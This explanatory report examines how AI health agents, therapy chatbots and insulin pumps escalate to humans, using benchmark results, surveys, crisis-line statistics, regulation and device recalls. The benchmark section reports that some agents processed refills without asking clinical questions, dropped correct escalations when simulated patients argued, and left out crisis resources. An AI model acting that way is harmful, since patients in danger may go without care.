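Real agents hold conversations and use tools, so a test should let them do both. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Amazon released in July, tested ten models as primary care agents, each with 1,200 simulated patients. The agent could see the patient's record and had 15 tools for booking appointments, requesting refills, messaging the doctor or putting the patient in a queue for a video visit. It had 15 turns to find out what was wrong by asking the patient questions.

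Two AI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, and an average of 3 was a pass. Two of the dimensions bear on escalation. For triage quality, the judges assessed whether the agent asked enough questions before acting, put the symptoms together sensibly, and recommended the right level of care, from self-care up to an ambulance. For clinical safety, a conversation automatically scored 1 if the agent made certain errors, including missing emergency symptoms or failing to give crisis resources in a mental health emergency.

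The models differed most on triage, where the weakest passed in 32% of conversations and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.8, passed in 88%. Pass rates on clinical safety ranged from 56% to 99%. Models at every level reliably escalated obvious emergencies, but they did much worse on routine requests from patients with complicated conditions. For example, a patient on several drugs who asks for a refill may also be getting steadily sicker, but the agents often processed the refill without asking any clinical questions.

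A trigger based on a list of warning signs can't fire on a symptom that nobody asked about, and an agent that treats a refill request as paperwork will be confident that it handled the request well. Requiring the agent to ask two or three screening questions before any refill would probably do more than lowering the confidence threshold. Amazon's team tried something similar by adding screening and safety principles to the agent's instructions, and pass rates rose to nearly 99% on every dimension with the same underlying model.

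The patient's manner also affected triage, which was worst when the simulated patient was sceptical, stoic or terse. Some of the weakest agents dropped a correct escalation when the patient argued. Leaving out crisis resources was the most common safety failure, and it accounted for almost all of the rare outright failures among the best models. Vatanparvar and colleagues conclude that developers should make providing crisis resources automatic rather than leave it to the model's judgement. *Large language models for late-life depression* also reported incomplete crisis responses. ChatGPT gave a complete one in 12 of 30 answers, Gemini in 8 and Doubao in 4.

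The two models used as judges were also among those tested and ranked first and second overall. This is a possible source of bias, although they scored the conversations without seeing which model had produced them. Clinicians who scored a sample of 75 conversations came within one point of the judges on triage 84% of the time and were generally more lenient. Both the patients and the help were simulated, so an agent got credit for sending someone to the right place whether or not a real nurse would have been free to answer.

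### What prescribers want from escalation

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, June 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with authority to prescribe. Three quarters were physicians, and most came from a single university-associated hospital system. The survey asked how calibrated escalation, in which the agent stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a defined threshold, would affect their willingness to let AI agents prescribe. The strongest answer, that they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without it, was chosen by 67.4%.

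The question had no option for people who oppose AI prescribing altogether, and many of them probably picked the strongest answer available, so that answer doesn't show that a respondent would permit AI prescribing with a clinician's sign-off. For refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients, 23.5% supported AI prescribing without sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and high-risk refills.

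The clinicians also compared two agents with one that never escalates. On what appears to be a five-point scale, with 3 as "about the same", they rated the calibrated agent 3.71 on average for patient safety and the uncalibrated one 2.06. They thought uncalibrated escalation was less safe than none. This is plausible if staff relax because they believe the agent will call them. But an uncalibrated agent will still catch some errors, and the bare labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated" may have influenced their ratings.

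LaRocco and colleagues asked who should set the escalation threshold, and no single option won a majority. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while a combined 59.5% chose various outside or shared bodies, such as a regulator, an independent clinical board or a group that includes patients. The reluctance to leave it to the company is understandable, because a company that pays for the reviews saves money whenever its agent doesn't escalate a case. But a regulator can't know how many nurses a clinic has on a Sunday night. One workable split would be for an outside body to set a limit on missed escalations and for the clinic to prove that it has enough staff to meet it.

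Clinicians' preferences also depended on why the agent was uncertain. When several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted to see the options with the agent's confidence in each. When the agent had encountered few similar patients, 47% wanted only the clinical data, with no recommendation. That preference seems sensible, because a recommendation could anchor the clinician's judgment.

### How the threshold determines the wait

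Every escalation threshold produces a number of cases per hour that someone has to answer. If a service has 600 conversations an hour and escalates 5% of them, its nurses receive 30 cases an hour. Four nurses who spend six minutes on each case can handle 40, so they appear to have plenty of spare capacity.

Call centres use a standard queue model, Erlang C, to work out how long people wait. Let *a* be the average number of nurses the work would keep busy, here 30 × 6/60 = 3, and let *c* be the number of nurses. The chance that a patient has to wait at all is

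*P* = *B* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*^(*c*−1)/(*c*−1)! + *B*), where *B* = (*a*^*c*/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*)

With *a* = 3 and *c* = 4, *B* is 13.5 and the other terms add up to 13, so *P* = 13.5/26.5, or about 51%. The mean wait is *P* divided by the spare capacity:

0.51 / (40 − 30) hours ≈ 3 minutes

Suppose a slightly more cautious agent escalates 6.5% of conversations, or 39 an hour. The nurses can still handle 40, but their spare capacity has fallen from ten cases an hour to one.

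| Share escalated | Nurses | Share of time nurses are busy | Chance of having to wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 75% | 51% | 3 minutes |
| 6.5% | 4 | 97.5% | 95% | 57 minutes |
| 5% | 5 | 60% | 24% | about 40 seconds |
| 6.5% | 5 | 78% | 52% | just under 3 minutes |

Nine extra cases an hour increase the wait from three minutes to nearly an hour, and adding one nurse reverses the increase. If the agent escalates more than 6.67% of requests, cases arrive faster than four nurses can clear them, and the queue grows for as long as demand lasts. In Utah, unnecessary escalations alone made up almost 9% of requests.

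The mean also doesn't show how many patients wait a long time. At a 5% escalation rate, about one patient in ten waits more than ten minutes with four nurses, compared with fewer than one in a hundred with five.

The model assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of six minutes, that any nurse can take any case in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up waiting. The 57-minute wait also assumes that the queue has had time to settle. That would take days with the nurses busy 97.5% of the time, so waits would be shorter during a shift that started with an empty queue. Other assumptions make the model too optimistic, because real demand comes in bursts, such as on a Monday morning or during a flu outbreak, and nurses take breaks.

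Sorting the queue greatly shortens the wait for urgent cases. Suppose one in ten of the 39 cases is marked urgent and goes to the next free nurse. The same model gives urgent cases a mean wait of about a minute and a half, and the others just over an hour. But the agent has to mark the right cases, and the tests of triage suggest that it would mark far too many. If it marked all of them, the mean wait would be the same as without sorting.

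The wait also changes the escalation rule, because *C* includes the harm from delay. When nurses have time to spare, an extra review takes six minutes of one nurse's time. When they are nearly at capacity, it also delays every patient behind it in the queue, some of whom may be seriously ill. A threshold chosen by considering one patient alone can therefore be wrong for the whole queue. A clinic could raise the threshold at busy times, but then a patient's chance of reaching a nurse would depend on the time of day. It would usually be better to keep a spare nurse on call and bring them in before the queue builds up.

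### Where no clinician can take the case

Some clinics cannot add another nurse. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, August 2026) describes AI diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa in which no clinician has to review the output before someone acts on it. In Tanzania, tuberculosis programmes use CAD4TB software to read chest X-rays, and it can run at remote sites with no internet and no trained reader. In Zambia, AI screens for tuberculosis and for eye disease caused by diabetes, and patients have no formal way to ask a person to check the result. In Ghana, mobile networks and digital health companies offer chatbots that collect symptoms and recommend whether to seek care.

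The X-ray and eye systems do one fixed task, so they aren't agents in the sense of Xu and colleagues' survey. But an agent used in the same places may have the same problem, where it correctly decides that a case needs a person and has nobody to send it to.

Brown and Yamoah argue that every such system should let a patient or clinician demand human review before the output takes effect. A system without this option would fail their standard, however accurate it was. They present this as a hypothesis and leave the question of how feasible human review is in poorly resourced clinics to future research.

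The hardest part of the proposal is applying it to programmes that use AI because radiologists and doctors are scarce. A strict rule could close a screening site that finds cases that would otherwise be missed, and a clinic with no doctor can't offer review on the spot. But these systems differ a lot in how quickly they could cause harm and in what kind of review would be good enough.

Untreated tuberculosis usually causes harm over weeks or months, so a radiologist in a city could read a batch of doubtful X-rays every few days. Health workers could then call back the patients whom the software had wrongly cleared. Patients with a negative result need this review most, because those with a positive result get further tests anyway. Sites without internet could send the images on a memory card.

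Someone with crushing chest pain may message a chatbot in Ghana, and a review three days later would be too late to help. The chatbot has to tell the patient directly to go to a named hospital that is open and has the right equipment. Its designers have to keep the list of hospitals up to date. They also have to account for the journey when they set the threshold for referral, because a needless referral may mean a day's travel and the loss of a week's income for a family, while a missed one may still lead to a death.

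## The Therabot trial and the handling of suicide risk

Someone who tells a chatbot at two in the morning that they want to die needs human help soon, but most clinics are closed then. The trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows what it takes to provide that help, because staff read everything users wrote.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 American adults, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot straight away and put the others on a waiting list. On average, users spent more than six hours with the chatbot.

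Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Those are large improvements, but some people get better without treatment, and the comparison group was on a waiting list, which is easy for any therapy to outperform. The results also reflect the combined effect of Therabot and its staff, since nobody tested the chatbot without people reading its conversations.

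### Who read the messages

Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, described the safety arrangements to an FDA advisory committee in November 2025. According to the *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) checked for signs of a crisis and offered the user ways to escalate. Staff also monitored every message "in near real time", assessed the risk when necessary and intervened clinically.

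This was slower than the live supervision in Boston, where a physician could intervene during a chat with AMIE, but much faster than reviewing a monthly sample. A Therabot user would read a bad reply before any staff member did, and would then hear from a person.

Staff intervened 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. A classifier that looks for users in crisis probably wouldn't have caught most of the 13 errors, because a chatbot can give bad advice to someone who is calm. Many of them might have gone uncorrected if staff hadn't been reading the conversations.

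The 15 safety interventions are harder to interpret because the count doesn't separate the cases the classifier flagged from those that staff found by reading. A clinic would need that breakdown before it ended staff review. If the classifier flagged all 15, the reading added little to crisis detection, but if it flagged only eight, a service that relied on it alone would have missed the other seven.

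Reading every conversation would also take a large staff. The trial produced at least 636 hours of conversation (106 users at six hours each). A service with 100,000 similar users would produce about 600,000 hours. If staff could read a conversation in a third of the time it took to write, and all of it fell within one month, the service would need about 1,250 full-time readers. Jacobson says in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has an average of 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The shortage of therapists that creates the need for such a service would also make it hard to hire that many readers.

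### A crisis message at 2 a.m.

Suppose a woman with depression writes to a chatbot at 2 a.m. that she is thinking of killing herself tonight. Nobody can know whether she will be safe until morning or harm herself within minutes.

If she is in a trial like Therabot's, the classifier should flag the message within seconds and show her ways to get help. A staff member then reads the exchange, judges the risk and contacts her. Jacobson's phrase "near real time" doesn't specify how many minutes this takes or whether anyone was reading at that hour. With a night shift, she could plausibly get a call by 2:10. If staff started reading at eight, she would wait six hours with only the options on her screen.

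In the second arrangement, software pages an on-call clinician, who has to wake up, read the conversation, decide what to do and phone the woman in the example. The nearest evidence comes from a pilot study, *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, in which 8% of participants triggered an automated safety alert and reviewers looked at every alert within two hours. At that speed, a reviewer would see her alert by 4:00 at the latest. None of the alerts in the pilot met the criteria for contacting the participant, so it didn't test whether reviewers could reach someone in danger.

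The on-call clinician also depends completely on the classifier, because nobody reads the messages it doesn't flag. If it misses the patient's message, the clinician gets no alert that night. Staffing is the other weak point. Gray Sky AI's app brings in a licensed counsellor when a conversation suggests abuse or a risk of harm. At the FDA meeting, the company's chief executive was asked about companies that would meet such a requirement with too few people. He answered that regulations must require enough licensed professionals for the number of users.

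In the third arrangement, a consumer chatbot displays the number of a crisis line, usually 988 in the United States, and the company does nothing further. Nobody responds unless the woman calls the line herself, so the response takes as long as she takes to call plus the time the line takes to answer.

Nix reported in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. ChatGPT Health's disappearing crisis banner was one example.

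### How quickly 988 answers

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a network of more than 200 crisis centres that answer calls, texts and online chats at any hour. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the lifeline's performance from July 2022 to September 2025 in *Suicide Prevention* (2026).

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
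| Average time to answer, by month | 31 to 39 seconds | 44 seconds to over 12 minutes | 27 seconds to over 4 minutes |
| Share answered | About 83% in July 2022, about 90% in September 2025 | About 82% to 100%, depending on the month | About 70% to 99%, depending on the month |
| Wait before a national backup centre takes over | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |

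Nearly all unanswered contacts count as abandoned, meaning the person disconnected or the connection failed before a counsellor picked up. About 10% of calls, or roughly 46,000, ended this way in September 2025. In the worst months, the share reached about 18% for texts and 30% for chats. Some of these people had changed their minds about wanting help then, and others lost the connection for technical reasons. The figures don't measure how many gave up because of the wait.

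A woman who calls at 2:05 will therefore probably be talking to a counsellor before 2:06. If she texts, the wait is much harder to predict. Text conversations keep counsellors busy for longer, and some states don't staff their local text and chat services around the clock, so national centres have to handle more of the conversations. In June and July 2024, a surge in texts and chats lengthened waiting times and reduced the share answered.

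The share of calls answered also varies widely by state. In September 2025, it ranged from about 57% to 100%. Callers who choose the Spanish-language service have no backup centre and no maximum wait, because the backup centres work only in English.

Newer figures are less complete. Response times for calls were steady throughout fiscal 2025 but varied widely for texts and chats, according to a second GAO report, from August, covered in Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). In Alabama, the average time to answer fell from 46 seconds in July 2022 to 17 seconds in June 2026, and in-state centres answered 93% of contacts, according to the Alabama Department of Mental Health's *988* (2026).

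On this evidence, a chatbot should offer the call first. It should still offer texting, since some people can't speak safely where they are and others won't phone a stranger.

But how fast the line answers may matter less than whether people call it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 users who see the number call it, which is an invented figure. With 90% of calls answered, 18 reach a counsellor. Answering every call would raise that to 20, while persuading another 20 users to call would raise it to 36 at the same answer rate. The third arrangement's biggest gap is users who see the number but don't call, and the 988 statistics don't cover them.

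### Alerts to a trusted contact

OpenAI has tried to narrow that gap by involving someone the user knows. It already offered alerts to parents of teenagers with linked accounts, and in May 2026 it began rolling out a similar feature for adults, which *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes. A user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to talk to the contact first. Trained reviewers then look at the case. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, by text or in the app.

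The company aims to complete the review in under an hour, so in the 2 a.m. example, a message might reach the woman's sister by three. If the sister's phone is on silent until seven, the response time is five hours. A sister who is awake and lives nearby may help more than any stranger on a hotline. Trusted Contact is a useful addition to the crisis number, but too slow and uncertain to replace it.

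It also does nothing for people who haven't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a new user saw no mention of the feature at sign-up, and that ChatGPT's voice mode, which doesn't support the feature, at first failed to recognise it. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thinks it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency, which seems clearly right and inexpensive.

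The privacy objection is that many people confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody else to find out. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). An alert might have helped someone in her position. But a user who knows that an alert could go to her mother may stop telling the chatbot the truth, leaving the classifier with nothing to detect.

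OpenAI's design helps protect privacy. Users choose whether to join and whom to name, they can remove the contact at any time, and the alert contains no transcript. But because the system is voluntary, it misses many of the people at greatest risk. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people who are seriously thinking about suicide believe they are a burden on others. Somebody who believes that is unlikely to name a friend as a contact. However, members of peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they wanted this option, to set up while they were thinking clearly.

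OpenAI also concedes that an alert may not reflect exactly what a user is going through. False alarms are hard to avoid when few users are in danger. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 enrolled users are in serious danger in a given week, and that the monitoring software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. These rates are hypothetical and fairly optimistic. The software would flag 18 people in danger and about 100 who are not, so about 85% of the flags would be wrong.

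Human review makes a large difference. If reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases the software flags and dismiss 90% of the false ones, about 16 correct alerts and 10 false ones go out. But the reviewers also dismiss two people in danger, in addition to the two the software missed.

Ten false alarms are worth accepting for 16 real ones if a false alarm leads only to an awkward phone call. They would be much harder to justify if the alert went to the police or an employer. A friend who gets several mistaken alerts may also start to ignore them. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association made a similar point to the FDA's committee about dashboards that warn clinicians, saying that the alerts are frequent and clinicians often don't read them.

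### What California requires

California passed SB 243, one of the first laws on this subject, in October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, which broadly means AI systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Under the chaptered text (California Legislature, *CA SB243*), an operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line or similar service, and the operator must publish details of the protocol.

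In effect, the law makes the third arrangement the minimum. An operator complies by showing the crisis number to the woman at 2:00, even if nobody reads her message or checks whether she called. The duty is modest but worthwhile, because many chatbots fail to make the referral.

From 1 July 2027, operators must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. According to *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the reports include the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and the protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, which operators must measure with evidence-based methods. The reports contain no personal information about users, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

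A count of referrals is a poor measure of protection because it doesn't show how many people got help. The count will be very high if a chatbot shows a crisis line's phone number to anyone who mentions a bad day, and low if its classifier misses half of all crises. A count of users who tapped the phone number would be more useful, and an app can record it without storing who they were. Independent tests with scripted crises would show how many referrals a chatbot misses.

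### What the FDA's advisers asked for

On 6 November 2025, the FDA's advisory committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The committee's advice doesn't bind the agency.

The committee wanted a clinician to evaluate the patient before prescribing the device and to agree a plan with them in case symptoms got worse. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records suggestions that developers add a "single tap" button for reaching further support, such as emergency services, and that the labelling include crisis information. For trials, the committee favoured better comparisons than a waiting list. It also asked for evidence on how often a device misses a safety event, and for testing in stages, starting under clinician oversight.

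These suggestions would improve on a bare crisis number. With a plan agreed in advance, the woman would at least know whom to call, and one tap is easier than looking up a number. But she would still have to start the escalation herself, and the advice sets no time limit for a response. The missed-event rate is probably the most valuable item on the list, because it would show whether a service could safely rely on its classifier instead of having staff read every message.

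The committee was more cautious about selling such a device over the counter, which it would consider only for people with mild depression and an existing diagnosis, and only with clear ways to reach a person. It thought current AI systems could not reliably detect suicidality in people without a diagnosis, and it wanted any future product for them to be able to stop use or escalate when uncertain. For children and adolescents, members supported continuous clinician oversight and were strongly uncomfortable with any use without it.

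Speakers at the meeting also disagreed about which products need such rules. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a consumer app for stress and relationship problems, argued that wellness chatbots can stay low-risk under existing guidance. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research replied, in effect, that the distinction between wellness and treatment doesn't hold because vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis. Zuckerman's argument is stronger on escalation. A user's danger doesn't depend on whether the company calls its product therapy, so every product that invites people to talk about their distress needs a working way to connect them with a person, though not necessarily a clinical trial.

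The FDA (2026) next released a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, on 18 August, and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Under the paper's approach, risk would depend on how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). A chatbot that treats depression without anyone reading the conversations would presumably score high on both. Reuter reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) that the agency received hundreds of comments.

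*Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page from a company that sells a mental health app, reports that the FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries by late September 2026, none of them a generative AI product for a mental health condition. The committee's advice therefore does not yet apply to any authorised product. The advice also does not cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, where NPR estimates that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm.

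## Automated insulin delivery and its timed return to a safe default

Many people with diabetes wear an automated insulin delivery system, which gives them a powerful drug day and night without anyone approving the doses. The system is a dosing algorithm, not a conversational agent, but it belongs in a comparison of oversight because it acts without approval and its makers have had years to test rules for what it does when it can't keep operating.

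### The loop of sensor, algorithm and pump

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. Their blood sugar climbs over hours if they get too little insulin, but too much can lower it enough to cause a seizure or death, sometimes within an hour.

An automated system continuously estimates the glucose level with a sensor under the skin, calculates the insulin dose with an algorithm, and delivers it with a pump through a thin tube. Tandem Diabetes Care's *t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Control-IQ+ Technology User Guide* describes one current product. The Control-IQ+ algorithm runs on the pump, so the system can keep dosing if the wearer's phone dies.

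Every five minutes, Control-IQ+ predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, according to Tandem Diabetes Care's *Control-IQ+ Technology*. It can then raise, lower or suspend the basal rate, the steady flow of background insulin, as Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* explains. It can also give a bolus, a larger single dose, to bring down high glucose. The wearer still enters meals and exercise. Omnipod 5, another system, also adjusts insulin every five minutes but predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead, according to a comparison by the diabetes educators' association ADCES (2026).

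Automated insulin delivery is at least A3, and arguably A4, on the A0 to A4 scale. The wearer supervises it, but is asleep for about a third of the time.

Each basal adjustment commits the wearer to very little insulin. At a basal rate of 0.9 units an hour, five minutes of insulin comes to 0.9/12 = 0.075 units. Nobody can remove delivered insulin from the body, but the algorithm can adjust delivery at the next reading, before a small error grows.

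### When the sensor signal drops out

Suppose a man with a programmed basal rate of 0.9 units an hour rolls over at 2:00 a.m. and blocks the signal between his sensor and his t:slim X2 pump.

- **2:05.** The next reading doesn't arrive, and three dashes replace the number on the pump's screen. Control-IQ+ keeps running.
- **2:20.** Automation stops. The pump delivers the 0.9 units an hour in his settings, with no automatic adjustments.
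- **3:10.** He rolls back and the readings resume. Control-IQ+ restarts by itself.

Tandem Diabetes Care's *Using Personal Profiles with Control-IQ Technology* gives the 20-minute limit and a cap of 3 units an hour on the fallback rate. Patient advice from the London hospital trust UCLH describes the automatic restart. Twenty minutes is about four missed readings. Since the algorithm predicts 30 minutes ahead, its last prediction still covers the next ten minutes when the pump stops relying on it.

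If the man wakes up, he can follow Tandem Diabetes Care's *Gaps in the CGM Trend Graph with FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus*, which advises wearers without readings to check their blood with a meter, treat a high or low result, and not ignore symptoms. He can also turn the automation off and leave the pump running. The best feature of the design is that the pump returns to 0.9 units even if he doesn't hear an alarm or press anything.

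The preset rate is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong. If Control-IQ+ had suspended his insulin at 1:50 because he was heading for a low, going back to 0.9 units at 2:20 could make the low worse. If his glucose was high, the preset rate wouldn't correct it. The cap also has a drawback, because somebody whose settings call for 3.5 units an hour gets half a unit less every hour. That makes high glucose more likely, but high glucose usually does its damage more slowly than low glucose.

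One version of Control-IQ+ misread glucose trends across gaps in the sensor data, according to an FDA recall record that covers 85 units. Wearers were told to turn off Control-IQ+ immediately and keep using the pump on its programmed settings. This allowed treatment to continue without the faulty software, but each wearer had to read the message and turn the software off.

### Why the pump shouldn't just stop

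Switching an insulin pump off completely is dangerous. Pumps use fast-acting insulin that wears off within hours, so the wearer has no long-acting dose in reserve. A lack of insulin can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis (Healthcare Purchasing News, *FDA Warns Users of Continuous Glucose Monitors That Some May Fail*). For a pump, the "safe state" referred to in the EU's AI Act would be a modest dose.

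If a pump loses its sensor signal at midnight while the wearer is asleep, it returns to the preset rate at 12:20, and the wearer will probably be fine. If the pump instead suspends insulin at midnight and the wearer sleeps through the alarm until seven, they will have gone seven hours without insulin and may need hospital care.

Something close to the second case has happened many times. On 25 November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain pumps of a smaller model, the Tandem Mobi, which can report a blocked tube when insulin is flowing normally. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the wearer acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). The company wrote to customers, and *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) repeats the advice to check the pump's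 serial number.

The 1,248 injuries can't be converted into a rate without the number of pumps in use, and some of those people might have had high glucose anyway. But the mechanism is plausible. Suspending delivery does little harm if the tube really is blocked, because the insulin wasn't arriving, whereas a false alarm makes the pump stop a treatment that was working. A needless escalation in a nurses' queue mostly wastes time, but on this pump it can put the patient in hospital.

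Other faults in Tandem's pumps have stopped insulin delivery. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* describes a phone app that repeatedly crashed and restarted, draining the pump's battery. University of Washington's *Tandem insulin pump error prompts urgent correction* reports figures on a fault in the alarm speaker, and the FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) describes one in the vibration motor.

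| Fault | What happened to the insulin | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mobi: false alarm about a blocked tube | Suspended until the wearer resumed it | 1,248 serious injuries |
| t:slim X2: phone app crashed repeatedly | Stopped if the battery ran out | 224 injuries |
| t:slim X2: fault in the alarm speaker | Stopped | 59 injuries in 700 reported events |
| Mobi: false fault in the vibration motor | Stopped, and the pump no longer worked | 4 serious injuries |

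The pump's vibration motor only buzzes to get the wearer's attention. When the pump wrongly detected a fault in the motor, it stopped delivering insulin and disconnected from the sensor and the phone app. A pump that can't warn its wearer is risky, but this precaution removed both the insulin and the glucose readings. It would probably have been safer to keep delivering insulin at the preset rate for a few hours and sound the warning through the speaker.

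In all these cases, the wearer's last resort is a backup method of giving insulin, such as a pen or syringe, and it works only if they have one with them.

### What the FDA and the standard ask of a fallback

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives general rules for devices that measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically, including insulin systems and some ventilators and anaesthesia machines. It defines a fallback mode as the mode a device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating normally. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for such controllers.

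The FDA lists its September 2023 guidance as final. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers follow the standard's clauses on fallback modes, alarms, usability and data logging, and cites the July 2020 edition. The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

In one of the FDA's examples, a device that delivers a drug automatically loses its sensor connection, warns the user and continues delivery at a predetermined level, which is almost exactly what the t:slim X2 does. The FDA also wants the screen to show how much drug the patient has had, the history of vital signs, why the mode changed and how to fix the problem. A nurse arriving at the bedside, or a patient who has just woken up, needs all of this to choose the next dose.

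Before automation resumes, the device should prompt the user to report any treatment given in the meantime. This matters for a pump that restarts by itself. If the man injected insulin from a pen at 2:45 and didn't enter the dose, the pump has no record of it, and Control-IQ+ could deliver more insulin on top.

The FDA's main recommendation on takeover is that a device in fallback mode must not interfere with a user who wants to control the treatment. When a fallback relies on a person, the manufacturer should consider how quickly users react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need, and then verify that they can carry out the task. The FDA sets no time limit, which is sensible for guidance that covers both anaesthesia and insulin, but it expects the manufacturer to compare users' reaction time with the time available to prevent a hazard. Neither the Boston study nor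 Utah's agreement with Doctronic includes such a test.

The guidance also calls for entrance criteria, conditions that a device must meet before automation begins. On the t:slim X2, for example, a user can't turn on Control-IQ without an active personal profile and a live sensor session, according to a quick reference sheet from Tandem Diabetes Care. The profile gives the wearer a dose to fall back on before the algorithm starts dosing.

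A device can hold a reading steady by giving more and more of a drug, so the ordinary alarm for that reading never sounds while the patient gets sicker. The FDA therefore also suggests alerting the user when the device nears its limits, such as when it has run at the maximum rate for longer than expected.

### When the warning doesn't arrive

Control-IQ+ runs on the pump, but many of the related warnings go through phones and company servers. Parents often rely on these warnings when a child is asleep in another room or at a friend's house. *Parents of Children With Diabetes Are Furious Following the Blackout* (Mukherjee, 2019) describes Follow, a service from the glucose sensor maker Dexcom that instantly notifies parents of dangerous swings in glucose.

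Dexcom's Follow service failed around midnight on the Friday of Thanksgiving weekend in 2019. O'Connor (2019) reported in the *New York Times* that thousands of people lost information they depended on, and that many parents learned of the failure only when they woke up on Saturday. According to MedTech Dive (2019), Dexcom restored the service to nearly normal late on Monday, almost three days after the failure began, but the service had another brief disruption on Tuesday morning.

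Dexcom knew about the problem early on Saturday, Pedersen (2019) reported, so it detected the problem much faster than it notified users. *The Dexcom Follow App Crash, and the Ensuing Outrage* describes how a writer for the diabetes site ASweetLife began to suspect a general failure about 18 hours in. She found nothing on Dexcom's website, but learned from its Facebook page that ten hours had passed between company updates and that callers heard a recording that didn't mention the outage. Some parents had deleted the app to try to fix it and then couldn't reinstall it. Dexcom's chief executive, Kevin Sayer, said he regretted not alerting users sooner, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Dexcom took hours to alert diabetic patients their glucose monitors weren't working*.

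Follow only relays readings, so the outage didn't stop the sensors from measuring glucose. It was dangerous because parents normally take a quiet phone to mean that the child is fine. An alert about the failed connection, sent independently of Follow's servers, would have let parents set an alarm clock and check glucose by hand.

The service has failed at other times since, including for an hour in 2021, which Dexcom (2021) traced to Google's cloud network. Pingoru's *Dexcom incident* (2023) records a problem with the Follow app that stayed open for 38 days and affected "some customers", though probably few of them lost data for all of that time. Pingoru's *Dexcom incident* (2025) records a disruption to push notifications that lasted two hours and 24 minutes. It began at 4:26 a.m. in New York, when a parent is least likely to check the app without a notification.

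The phone can also block a warning even when every server is working. On 5 February 2025, the FDA (2025) warned that users of glucose sensors, pumps and automated dosing systems had reported not receiving or not hearing alerts. The causes it identified included "do not disturb" settings, apps that go into "deep sleep" when unused, wireless earphones, and phone operating system updates that the medical app didn't support.

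The warning did not include a count of people affected, but some of the missed alerts may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). These users thought they had set up their alerts correctly, so a missed alarm was often the first sign of the fault. The FDA told them to check their settings regularly, especially after a phone update. These checks are worth doing, but they leave the patient to find a fault that an app could detect by sending itself a test alert.

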